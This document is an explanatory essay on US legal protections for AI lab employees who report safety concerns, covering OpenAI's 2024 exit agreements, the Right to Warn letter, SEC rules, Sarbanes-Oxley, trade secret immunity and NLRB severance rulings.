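# Legal protection of AI lab employees who speak to regulators or the press

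## What binds AI lab employees, and what the law can do about it

Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sign agreements that restrict what they may tell outsiders about their work. The agreements apply even when an employee concludes that a model is dangerous or that the company has misdescribed its tests. Whistleblower statutes and court rulings protect people from being punished by their employer for reporting wrongdoing or danger. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that no federal statute in the United States protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway workers, food-industry workers and people who file workplace-safety complaints, and the states have added their own laws.

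The people who build a model are often the only ones who know enough to see its risks. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) bases much of its case for protection on that point. Its authors, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold, add that inside information matters even in fields with far more supervision than AI. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

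These laws would apply differently to three people at a hypothetical lab. A researcher runs safety tests on new models and has nobody reporting to her. A team lead runs a project that several colleagues work on, in an organisation with few formal ranks. A contractor tests the same models for dangerous abilities and bills the lab by the hour.

### The agreements

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids employees from disclosing their employer's non-public information. Labs have an ordinary commercial reason to use one, since a rival that learned how a lab trained its model could skip years of research. But the usual wording is broad enough to cover safety test results as well as training methods. LawAI points out that a company can adopt such broad wording out of caution, without intending to silence critics.

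A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the employer, even when the criticism relies only on public facts. A year after leaving a lab, a researcher could breach one by writing that the lab's published safety report was thin.

Companies can use equity to pressure departing employees into signing such a clause. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. Someone who leaves no longer depends on the company for wages but may have much of their wealth in its stock, which the company may be able to cancel if they refuse to sign. OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign under this threat until May 2024, when the practice became public and the company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold stress that this promise did not change the law that had allowed the terms, so any other lab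 could still offer them. American courts start from freedom of contract, which lets a competent adult sign away most rights unless the agreement violates an important public policy.

Trade secret law applies even to someone who has signed no agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who steals one faces up to ten years in prison, but only if they meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. These requirements fit an engineer who takes a model's code to a competitor far better than a researcher who warns an official, so the researcher is more likely to face a civil suit than a prosecution.

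### Dismissal without a reason

Even an employee who had signed nothing could be fired for speaking. Most private-sector workers in the United States work at will, which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for a bad reason or for none, unless a law or contract forbids that reason. OnLabor's *Can workers have free speech rights* notes that union contracts require "just cause" for dismissal, but a lab researcher is unlikely to be covered by one. A whistleblower who wants to challenge a dismissal therefore has to find a law that forbids firing people for that kind of report, because showing that the dismissal was unfair is not enough.

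The First Amendment doesn't protect employees of private AI labs from their employers, because it restrains only the government. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), and lower courts apply it to private workplaces. *No, the First Amendment Doesn't Apply at Work*, a summary by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, describes a dairy worker who lost his job after refusing to remove Confederate flag stickers from his toolbox. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2004, observing that Congress had never extended free-speech rights to the private workforce. A government scientist would have a limited First Amendment claim, but private employees have to rely on other laws. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in a Hoover Institution discussion (2025), counted roughly half the states as limiting some private restrictions on speech and political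 activity. Many of those laws concern politics, though, and may not cover a technical warning about a model.

In many states, judges have also created an exception to at-will employment that bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Firing someone for a report that serves public safety or law enforcement often falls under this exception. But according to LawAI, employees can seldom predict how a particular court will rule, even with a lawyer's help.

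### Voiding a clause, forbidding retaliation, granting immunity

A legislature that wants to protect the researcher has three tools, and each deals with a different threat.

The law can make a clause unenforceable, so that a court will neither award the lab damages for a breach nor order the researcher to keep quiet. A stricter law penalises the company for using the clause. The SEC, for instance, brings charges against companies whose confidentiality agreements contain no exception for reports to the SEC. Such penalties are useful because an unenforceable clause can still deter a researcher, who may not know that it is void or may fear a lawsuit that could be expensive and stressful even if she won.

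The law can forbid retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or other punishment for speaking. An employee who is punished anyway can sue, or complain to a government agency, for compensation or to get her job back. This remedy comes after the harm, and she has to pursue it.

The law can also grant immunity, which defeats a lawsuit or prosecution over the disclosure itself. The main example is the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which shields certain confidential disclosures of trade secrets.

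A person can be protected from a trade secret claim, a contract claim or dismissal without being protected from the others. A researcher who believes her lab has broken a state reporting law might send a state official, in confidence, a memo that includes details of an unreleased training method. The U.S. Code (2021) gives her immunity under "any Federal or State trade secret law". That wording does not cover breach of contract, so the lab could still try to sue her under the confidentiality agreement, and it does not stop the lab from dismissing her. To keep her job, she needs a separate ban on retaliation. For an employee in California, that is Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. If she instead criticises the lab's safety report on a podcast, using only public information, and a court holds her non-disparagement clause void, she owes the lab nothing, but if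 she still works there, the lab can dismiss her unless some other law forbids it.

An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement has the strongest case for speaking out when reporting illegal conduct to the government, and a much weaker one when warning about lawful conduct or going to the press. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a July 2025 guide for AI staff, says an NDA cannot prevent a report of unlawful activity to the government, though it still advises talking to a lawyer first. LawAI is more pessimistic. It says companies can by default prevent most kinds of whistleblowing in most jurisdictions, and that courts only sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. The two disagree less than they seem to, because LawAI's claim also covers warnings about lawful conduct and warnings to the press.

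### Who speaks, about what, and through which channel

A protected disclosure is a report that meets all of a statute's conditions, which makes retaliation for it unlawful. The conditions concern who is speaking, what the report is about, and whether it goes to a manager, a regulator, a legislator, an outside organisation or the press.

Whether people are protected can depend on their job status, regardless of what they disclose. Some statutes cover only employees. LawAI thinks excluding contractors is a mistake for AI, because outside testers are well placed to notice a new danger first. Labour law also excludes people with certain kinds of authority over their colleagues, so team leads may not be covered. The trade secret immunity is unusually broad because it covers any "individual". Employers must give notice of it in their confidentiality agreements with employees, a term that includes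 contractors and consultants for this duty, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a plain-language summary of the statute. A lab that doesn't give someone this notice cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from them in a later federal trade secret suit.

The subject of a whistleblower's report causes more difficulty in AI than in older industries, because much of what worries staff breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine tests show that users could get its new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits after a disaster, but until then nobody can say with confidence that the company has acted illegally.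 An employee who told a government agency in confidence could not count on any remedy if the company fired her. That was the position in mid-2025, and California's SB 53 has since improved it for some staff. Even then, other laws already protected some workers who warned about lawful dangers. Federal employees are protected when they report "substantial and specific" dangers to the public, and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous safety conditions.

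American law gives the most protection to confidential reports to the government and the least to disclosures to the press. Trade secret immunity, for example, covers only court filings under seal and confidential disclosures to a government official or a lawyer, made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who took the cyberattack results to a newspaper would fail both requirements of the second category, because a journalist is neither an official nor a lawyer and the results reveal a danger but not a suspected violation of law.

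LawAI gives two reasons for keeping protection narrow. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and a public account of a dangerous ability might help someone reproduce it. These are good reasons for secrecy about a model's code or the details of an attack, but they are much weaker against an employee who tells a reporter that the lab skipped a test it had promised to run, because that information would be of little use to a competitor or a terrorist. A law that protects only disclosures made through government channels leaves both kinds unprotected when they are made to the press.

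### The National Labor Relations Act

The federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (NLRA) protects some speech by private-sector employees even when no one has broken a law. It gives them the right to organise, to bargain collectively and to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection" (National Archives, *Milestone Documents*). Employees have these rights, known as Section 7 rights, with or without a union. Concerted activity means action with or on behalf of co-workers, so the Act does not cover a purely personal complaint. It also may not cover a warning about danger to the public, as opposed to one about the staff's own working conditions.

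NLRB's *Who We Are* describes the two separate authorities that enforce the NLRA. The National Labor Relations Board ("the Board"), which has five seats, decides cases much as a court would. Its General Counsel, whom the President appoints for four years, investigates charges against employers and decides which to prosecute. Congress split the two jobs in 1947. Neither the Board nor a court can review the General Counsel's refusal to prosecute, so an employee whose charge is turned down has nowhere else to take a claim under the NLRA. Crystal Carey has been General Counsel since January 2026.

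The protection also shifts with elections. According to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), the Board could not set precedent for about a year after President Trump removed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox. It regained a quorum in January 2026, and in August it gained a 3–1 Republican majority that intends to revisit rulings from the Biden years. Those rulings bind employers until the Board replaces them. The shifts may become faster because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that Congress could not shield members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor, Expanding Presidential Removal Power* (2026), the reasoning is likely to matter for the Board as well. A Board ruling that an employee relies on today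 may therefore be overturned before her case ends.

The NLRA protects only "employees", and the definition in Title 29 of the U.S. Code excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is, roughly, someone with real authority over other employees. A job title does not determine who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act*. Courts have also excluded managers, though the definition does not mention them.

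The NLRA therefore covers the researcher but not the contractor, provided the contractor is genuinely independent. Whether it covers the team lead depends on how much authority he has over the colleagues on his project. If he and the researcher signed the same letter of complaint, and the letter counted as concerted activity, the lab might be free to dismiss him for signing it but not her.

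## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the securities regulator

The public learned in May 2024 that OpenAI had used equity to keep former employees quiet. This led to an open letter, new policies at several labs and a complaint to the SEC, which enforces one of the few federal rules that already limit what a lab can put in its agreements.

### The exit papers

OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement with a confidentiality clause and a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper saw a copy and described it on 17 May 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

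OpenAI was a private company, and its staff held "units" instead of listed shares. Under a separation letter quoted by the blogger Hasnain from Vox's second report, people with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Many American employers ask departing staff for a release, but they usually pay extra for it, whereas OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

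Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed the papers, which were dated April 2023 and gave the holding company sweeping power over former employees' units. His signature doesn't prove that he read the passages granting that power. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but Kwon had signed the separation letter himself.

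### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's retreat

Because the agreement was secret, outsiders learned its terms only after someone declined to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and announced his resignation on the online forum LessWrong in April 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he confirmed on 11 May that he had turned the agreement down and that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

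He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so his refusal preserved his right to criticise the company, but only without using its non-public information.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Vox's first article, according to Piper. On 23 May it told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. CNBC saw the memo, and NBC Los Angeles reported on it. A spokesperson added that the company had never taken vested equity from anyone. If that is right, hundreds of people kept quiet for about five years because of a threat that OpenAI never carried out.

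The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Under a mutual clause, the company also agrees not to disparage the employee. People who negotiated their own departure terms are the most likely to have one, so the exception may cover few people. Those few may include senior staff who know a great deal.

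Outsiders have struggled to check how many people OpenAI released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the agreement also forbade people to mention the clause, so a former employee's silence could mean that they had nothing to say or that they were still bound. AIWI counts five people who have confirmed their release, compared with more than 500 who may have signed. The low count is weak evidence that OpenAI withheld releases, since most people have no reason to announce one. The releases were also narrow. One early employee quoted an email that freed him from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms "but nothing else", which left any confidentiality terms in place.

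### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Bullock and Arnold note, the signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They made four requests of AI companies, which Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, summarised:

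1. Do not make or enforce agreements that stop former employees from criticising the company.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Do not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed them.

The fourth request goes furthest because it covers people who share confidential information about risks, according to AIWI's summary. The first would have required little change from the labs by then, since OpenAI had already promised most of it.

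Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI, seven of them former employees and four current. The other two were Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind employee, and Ramana Kumar, a former one. Five of the former OpenAI employees gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April.

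### What the labs changed

Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June, that it would not enforce the old ones and that anyone who had signed was free to say that they had. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, cited by AIWI, awards companies up to ten points for stating that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic received ten, OpenAI and Google seven each, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba none. The index scores public statements, so a company with a zero does not necessarily have harsher contracts.

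OpenAI was also the first major lab to publish its full whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, which it released in October 2024. The policy was already public when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked labs whether theirs were. AIWI's account, which runs to January 2026, found no other major lab that had published its full policy, though Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish it.

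The first version was fairly conventional. OpenAI (2024) barred retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and told staff they could report to any agency that enforces laws or regulations. But it listed AI safety as a ground for concern only where someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy. Employees who thought a launch was unwise were to raise their concerns with the team responsible for it.

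The version dated 12 January 2026 is broader. OpenAI (2026) invites any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and the person raising it doesn't need to identify a breach. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services", so it includes the team lead and the contractor. Staff may report to outside authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling the company first. The policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues.

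The internal process for these safety concerns is much lighter than the one for misconduct. A compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the decision was a business choice made properly. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation.

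The policy still prohibits going to the press, and lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct under unauthorised disclosure to third parties. It mentions only in an appendix for the European Union that the law may sometimes protect disclosure to the media or to civil society groups. For American staff, the outside authorities are all government bodies, so they do not include independent safety organisations. This gap is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes. When announcing the new text, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

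The promise of no retaliation may give employees very little protection in court. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly creates one and the employment contract does not disclaim it, and American technology companies routinely include language that preserves at-will employment. AIWI raised a related question about Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments. Anthropic describes these internal reports as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law it meant.

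AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. A policy that steers staff towards internal channels therefore sends them where retaliation commonly begins. Most people probably tell a manager first, though, so the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

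### The complaint and Rule 21F-17

Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements in June 2024. The complaint became public in July, when the Washington Post obtained a letter asking the agency to act on it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*, the letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. It also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and that they had to waive the payments Congress created for whistleblowers. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC can award the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected.

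The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids any action to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also treats restrictive wording as a violation in itself. The engineering company KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without approval from its lawyers. The SEC fined KBR $130,000 in 2015, although it knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped from reporting.

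The rule applies to private companies because it begins "No person" and is not limited to companies listed on a stock market. Private companies also sell securities, to venture investors and often to their own staff, and the ban on securities fraud applies to those sales. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards.

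Larger firms have paid more. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, partly for withholding departing employees' deferred pay until they confirmed that they had filed no complaints with the government. OpenAI did something similar with vested units. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. That is less than a thousandth of the $20 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise in late 2026, so a penalty on that scale would hurt a lab mainly through the publicity and the duty to correct its contracts.

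No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. The Washington Post reported that the agency responded to the complaint, but the agency has released no details. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote in August to ask about any SEC investigation and changes to the agreements. The SEC normally keeps its inquiries confidential, so it could have closed one without announcing it. OpenAI's promise to change its agreements would not by itself have ended the matter, because the SEC fined KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording.

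The rule also protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Suppose a lab tells investors that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, when it had skipped the tests. That could be securities fraud if the tests mattered to the investors' decision, and a clause that stops a researcher from telling the SEC would breach the rule. If the lab describes the same dangerous model honestly, there may be no securities violation to report. The rule doesn't stop a company from restricting what staff tell other agencies or the press, and it gives employees no right to sue over a clause. Under labour law, the National Labor Relations Board's *McLaren Macomb* ruling separately limits what employers may put in severance agreements.

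### Protection from dismissal under securities law

Dodd-Frank also forbids employers, including private companies, to retaliate against whistleblowers. An employee can go straight to federal court, and if she wins, she can get her job back and collect double her lost pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this ban protects only people who have provided information to the SEC, because the statute defines a whistleblower that way. A real-estate company had fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not gone to the SEC, so he could not sue under Dodd-Frank.

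An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation therefore has to report to the SEC before the company retaliates, and under the agency's 2020 rules the report must be in writing. This conflicts with the usual advice, and OpenAI's stated preference, to raise concerns internally first. A researcher who tells her manager that the company has misled its investors could be fired before she reports to the SEC and have no claim under Dodd-Frank.

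The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, fills part of that gap. It protects employees who report suspected violations to a supervisor, as well as those who go to a federal agency or Congress. It covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and violations of other federal laws against defrauding shareholders. An employee who reasonably believes she is reporting such a violation can be protected even if she is wrong. She has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and an arbitration clause in her contract cannot keep the case out of court.

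In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media. Boeing had fired two auditors after they gave a Seattle newspaper information about the company's internal controls.

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers companies with publicly registered securities, along with subsidiaries whose results appear in their accounts. Google DeepMind's American staff have long had the Act's protection through Alphabet, its listed parent, but Anthropic's staff gained it only recently. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration papers, which does not by itself bring a company under the Act. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

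OpenAI is still private, and until it lists, its employees generally have to go to the SEC to get federal protection for reporting securities fraud. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of that year, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported.

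Besides changing the right to sue, a listing requires a company to publish regular accounts of its business and risks, which gives staff many more statements to compare with what they know. A listing also weakens the company's hold over vested equity. While OpenAI was private, former employees depended on the company for chances to sell their units. Most existing holders of Anthropic stock face a lock-up of up to 180 days, although non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. After the lock-up, holders can ordinarily sell vested shares on the market without needing the company's goodwill, but unvested shares remain a source of pressure.

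The leading case on contractors is *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public but had no employees of their own, so nobody inside them could blow the whistle. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Sarbanes-Oxley protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. So if Anthropic hires a testing firm, that firm may not punish a tester for reporting that Anthropic has defrauded its shareholders. The ruling is less useful to a self-employed tester, because the Act protects "an employee" and the Court did not decide whether a self-employed person can qualify. The Court also left open how closely the reported fraud must relate to the contractor's work.

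### The trade secret immunity

A whistleblower who is legally protected from being fired could still be sued over trade secrets in her report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives her immunity from civil and criminal liability if she reports a suspected violation in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The report to an official can be indirect, so a lawyer can pass the material on.

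Because the violation need only be "suspected", the whistleblower does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The immunity applies to violations of any law, not just securities fraud. A lab employee could use it, for example, to report a suspected breach of export controls to the Commerce Department. It does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, though the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect some of those warnings.

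The Act also protects someone who sues her employer for retaliating against her for reporting a suspected violation. She may give the trade secret to her lawyer and use it in court if she files any document containing it under seal and discloses it only as the court orders. Without this provision, a fired researcher might have to reveal a secret to prove her case and then be sued for revealing it.

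The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he planned to use them to report a violation. A whistleblower may have to pay for a defence before the immunity protects her. She is safer if she takes only what the report needs and keeps a record of why she took it. The Act also does not excuse breaking into files she had no permission to open.

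The immunity and the two securities statutes cover supervisors, so the team lead has the same protection as the researcher. If they suspect that their lab has misled its investors, both can report it to the SEC in writing and be protected from dismissal. At Anthropic, though not yet at OpenAI, they would also be protected if they told a manager first. The self-employed contractor can use the trade secret immunity and can report to the SEC despite his confidentiality agreement, but he has no secure claim if the lab stops hiring him. These federal laws do not protect any of the three for giving the lab's trade secrets to a journalist.

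## McLaren Macomb: severance agreements under labour law

The NLRA can limit a severance agreement more broadly than the SEC's rule, which protects only communication with the SEC. The Act protects what employees tell each other, a union, other agencies and the press about their working conditions. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees in using their Section 7 rights. In 2023 the Board held that an employer can violate Section 8(a)(1) merely by offering a severance agreement with overly broad secrecy terms.

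### The hospital's offer

The NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023) began at a Michigan hospital with about 2,300 employees. In 2019 a union had won an election to represent about 350 of its service workers. After the pandemic closed outpatient services in March 2020, the hospital furloughed eleven of these workers, who greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre. In June, without telling the union, it made the furloughs permanent and offered each of them a severance agreement with a payment, which all eleven signed.

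The employees agreed to keep the terms secret from everyone except a spouse and their legal or tax advisers, unless a court or agency compelled them to speak. They also promised never to make statements to hospital staff or the public "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer" or of its affiliates, officers and employees. If they broke either promise, the hospital could seek a court order against them and recover its damages and legal fees.

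The Board found both terms unlawful. The ban on disparagement had no time limit and covered every kind of labour dispute. A former employee would have breached it by publicly accusing the hospital of violating labour law, and might have feared breaching it by helping an old colleague with a complaint. The secrecy term would have discouraged her from showing the agreement to the Board or warning colleagues who later received the same offer. The Board said much less about a further promise to keep proprietary information confidential, which is the promise an AI lab would care about most.

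Under two 2020 decisions, *Baylor University Medical Center* and *IGT*, the hospital could have offered these terms lawfully if it had done nothing else wrong. The Board reasoned that people were free to refuse such an agreement, that it applied only after they had left, and that it did not affect pay or benefits they had already earned. An offer was unlawful only if the circumstances were coercive, for example because the employer had illegally fired the person.

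In *McLaren Macomb* the Board overruled both decisions. It now asks whether the wording would tend to discourage employees from using their Section 7 rights, and whether the employer has tailored any restriction narrowly. The employer's motive is irrelevant, and so is whether the employee signs. The Board reasoned that if only signed agreements counted, employers would have an incentive to offer unlawful terms, because the Board could act only after someone had accepted them and then complained.

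One member, Marvin Kaplan, dissented in part. He agreed that the hospital had broken the law, but only by bypassing the union, and he would have kept the 2020 decisions.

### What the appeals court left undecided

In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit enforced the Board's order in full, but relied on much the same ground as Kaplan. The hospital had refused to bargain with the union and had dealt directly with its members. Those violations gave the eleven employees reason to think the hospital would use the agreements against them, so the offer was unlawful even under the 2020 test.

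The court therefore did not decide whether the wording of an agreement can make an offer unlawful by itself. It noted that, following a Supreme Court ruling earlier that year, it no longer defers to the Board's interpretation of the NLRA, so the Board would have to persuade it. A lab researcher would need the Board to win that argument, because a lab whose staff have no union cannot commit the violations that decided the hospital's case, and its exit agreement may be the only thing it has done wrong.

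A case now before the Board is much closer to hers. Leena Mammen, a radiologist in North Carolina, resigned in July 2023 while she still owed $25,000 of a signing bonus that her employer had paid as a loan. The practice offered to cancel the debt if she gave up her legal claims, agreed not to disparage it and kept the agreement secret. She did not sign, and the offer was the only violation alleged. The administrative law judge ruled for her in *Valley Radiology, P.A.* (Giannasi, 2026). The practice had conceded that its terms were unlawful under *McLaren Macomb*, which it hoped to get overturned.

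The judge ordered the practice to offer Mammen a new agreement without the two clauses and to post a notice for its staff. He refused to make it cancel the debt, because the violation was in the clauses, not the loan. Mammen filed her charge in August 2023 and waited two and a half years for this first decision, which awarded her no money. An order like this could free a former lab employee to speak, but it is a weak deterrent to a company willing to wait years for a ruling.

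### Rules for people who still work there

*McLaren Macomb* concerns agreements that employers offer to departing employees. Six months later, in *Stericycle*, the Board set a test for workplace rules that apply during employment, such as a staff handbook's confidentiality policy.

The General Counsel must first show that an employee could reasonably read the rule as restricting Section 7 activity. The Board takes the viewpoint of someone who depends on the job, is thinking of acting with colleagues and reads the rule without a lawyer. This showing makes the rule presumptively unlawful, even if a harmless reading is just as reasonable. The employer can rebut that presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not.

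*Stericycle* replaced the test from the Board's 2017 *Boeing* decision, under which the Board weighed a rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons for it. Under *Boeing*, the Board came to treat whole categories of rules as lawful whatever their wording, including rules against disparaging the employer. Employers did not have to show that a narrower rule would fail to serve their purposes.

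### A lab's clauses, before and after

Suppose a lab offers a departing researcher three months' pay in return for this promise:

> The Employee will never make a statement that might damage the Company's reputation, and will tell nobody what this agreement contains.

The offer would be unlawful under *McLaren Macomb*, for the same reasons as the hospital's. A lawyer who wanted to keep some protection for the lab might write this instead:

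> The Employee will not make statements about the Company that she knows to be false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. She will not disclose the amount of her severance pay. For three years she will not disclose the Company's trade secrets, such as model weights and unreleased training code.

The redraft follows advice from the Board's General Counsel at the time. Abruzzo (2023), in *Guidance in Response to Inquiries about the McLaren Macomb Decision*, wrote that a non-disparagement clause may be lawful if it covers only maliciously false statements. She wrote that time-limited clauses protecting trade secrets for good business reasons may also be lawful, and she accepted secrecy about the sum paid in a private settlement. Under the redraft, the researcher could publish an article calling the lab's safety report thin, as long as she believed it and revealed no trade secrets.

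A lab's everyday policy might contain a rule like this:

> Employees must not share internal information with anyone outside the Company.

A researcher who wanted to talk to a union or a reporter about her team's working hours could reasonably think that the rule forbade it. The lab could answer under *Stericycle* that it has to keep model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) away from thieves. That is a substantial interest, but a narrower rule would serve it:

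> Employees must not disclose model weights, source code, unreleased training methods or instructions for misusing a model. This rule does not restrict anyone from discussing pay, hours, staffing or other working conditions.

If the lab added "safety test results" to the list, the researcher could challenge the addition only by showing that it restricted Section 7 activity. It is harder to say whether a warning about a model's dangers counts as such activity. But a broad clause can fail because it discourages talk about pay, and once the lab withdraws the clause, it no longer restricts talk about safety either. The lab can limit that benefit by replacing the clause with a carefully drafted one. The order in Mammen's case allowed her employer to "rescind or revise" its terms.

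### Former employees, supervisors and savings clauses

Former employees can rely on *McLaren Macomb* because Section 7 rights do not depend on still working for the company. Abruzzo argued that the ruling also applied to agreements signed before it. A charge about the offer itself generally must be filed within six months, but in her view an employer that kept an unlawful clause in force was still breaking the law, so a former employee could challenge it later.

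Statutory supervisors and managerial employees generally cannot rely on either ruling, because the NLRA does not protect them. Abruzzo described one exception, from the 1982 Board decision *Parker-Robb Chevrolet*, which bars an employer from punishing a supervisor for refusing to violate other employees' rights. A team lead who refused to give his colleagues an unlawful severance agreement would therefore be protected even if he were a supervisor. Abruzzo thought the exception might also cover a severance agreement that an employer used to keep a supervisor from taking part in a Board case. The exception would not protect a supervisor who only wanted to criticise the lab after leaving.

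William Cowen, the acting General Counsel, withdrew Jennifer Abruzzo's guidance on *McLaren Macomb* in 2025. As National Law Review pointed out, his memorandum did not change the law, because only the Board or a court can overturn a Board ruling. *McLaren Macomb* and *Parker-Robb* both remained in effect, but employees no longer had a General Counsel committed to reading the severance ruling broadly.

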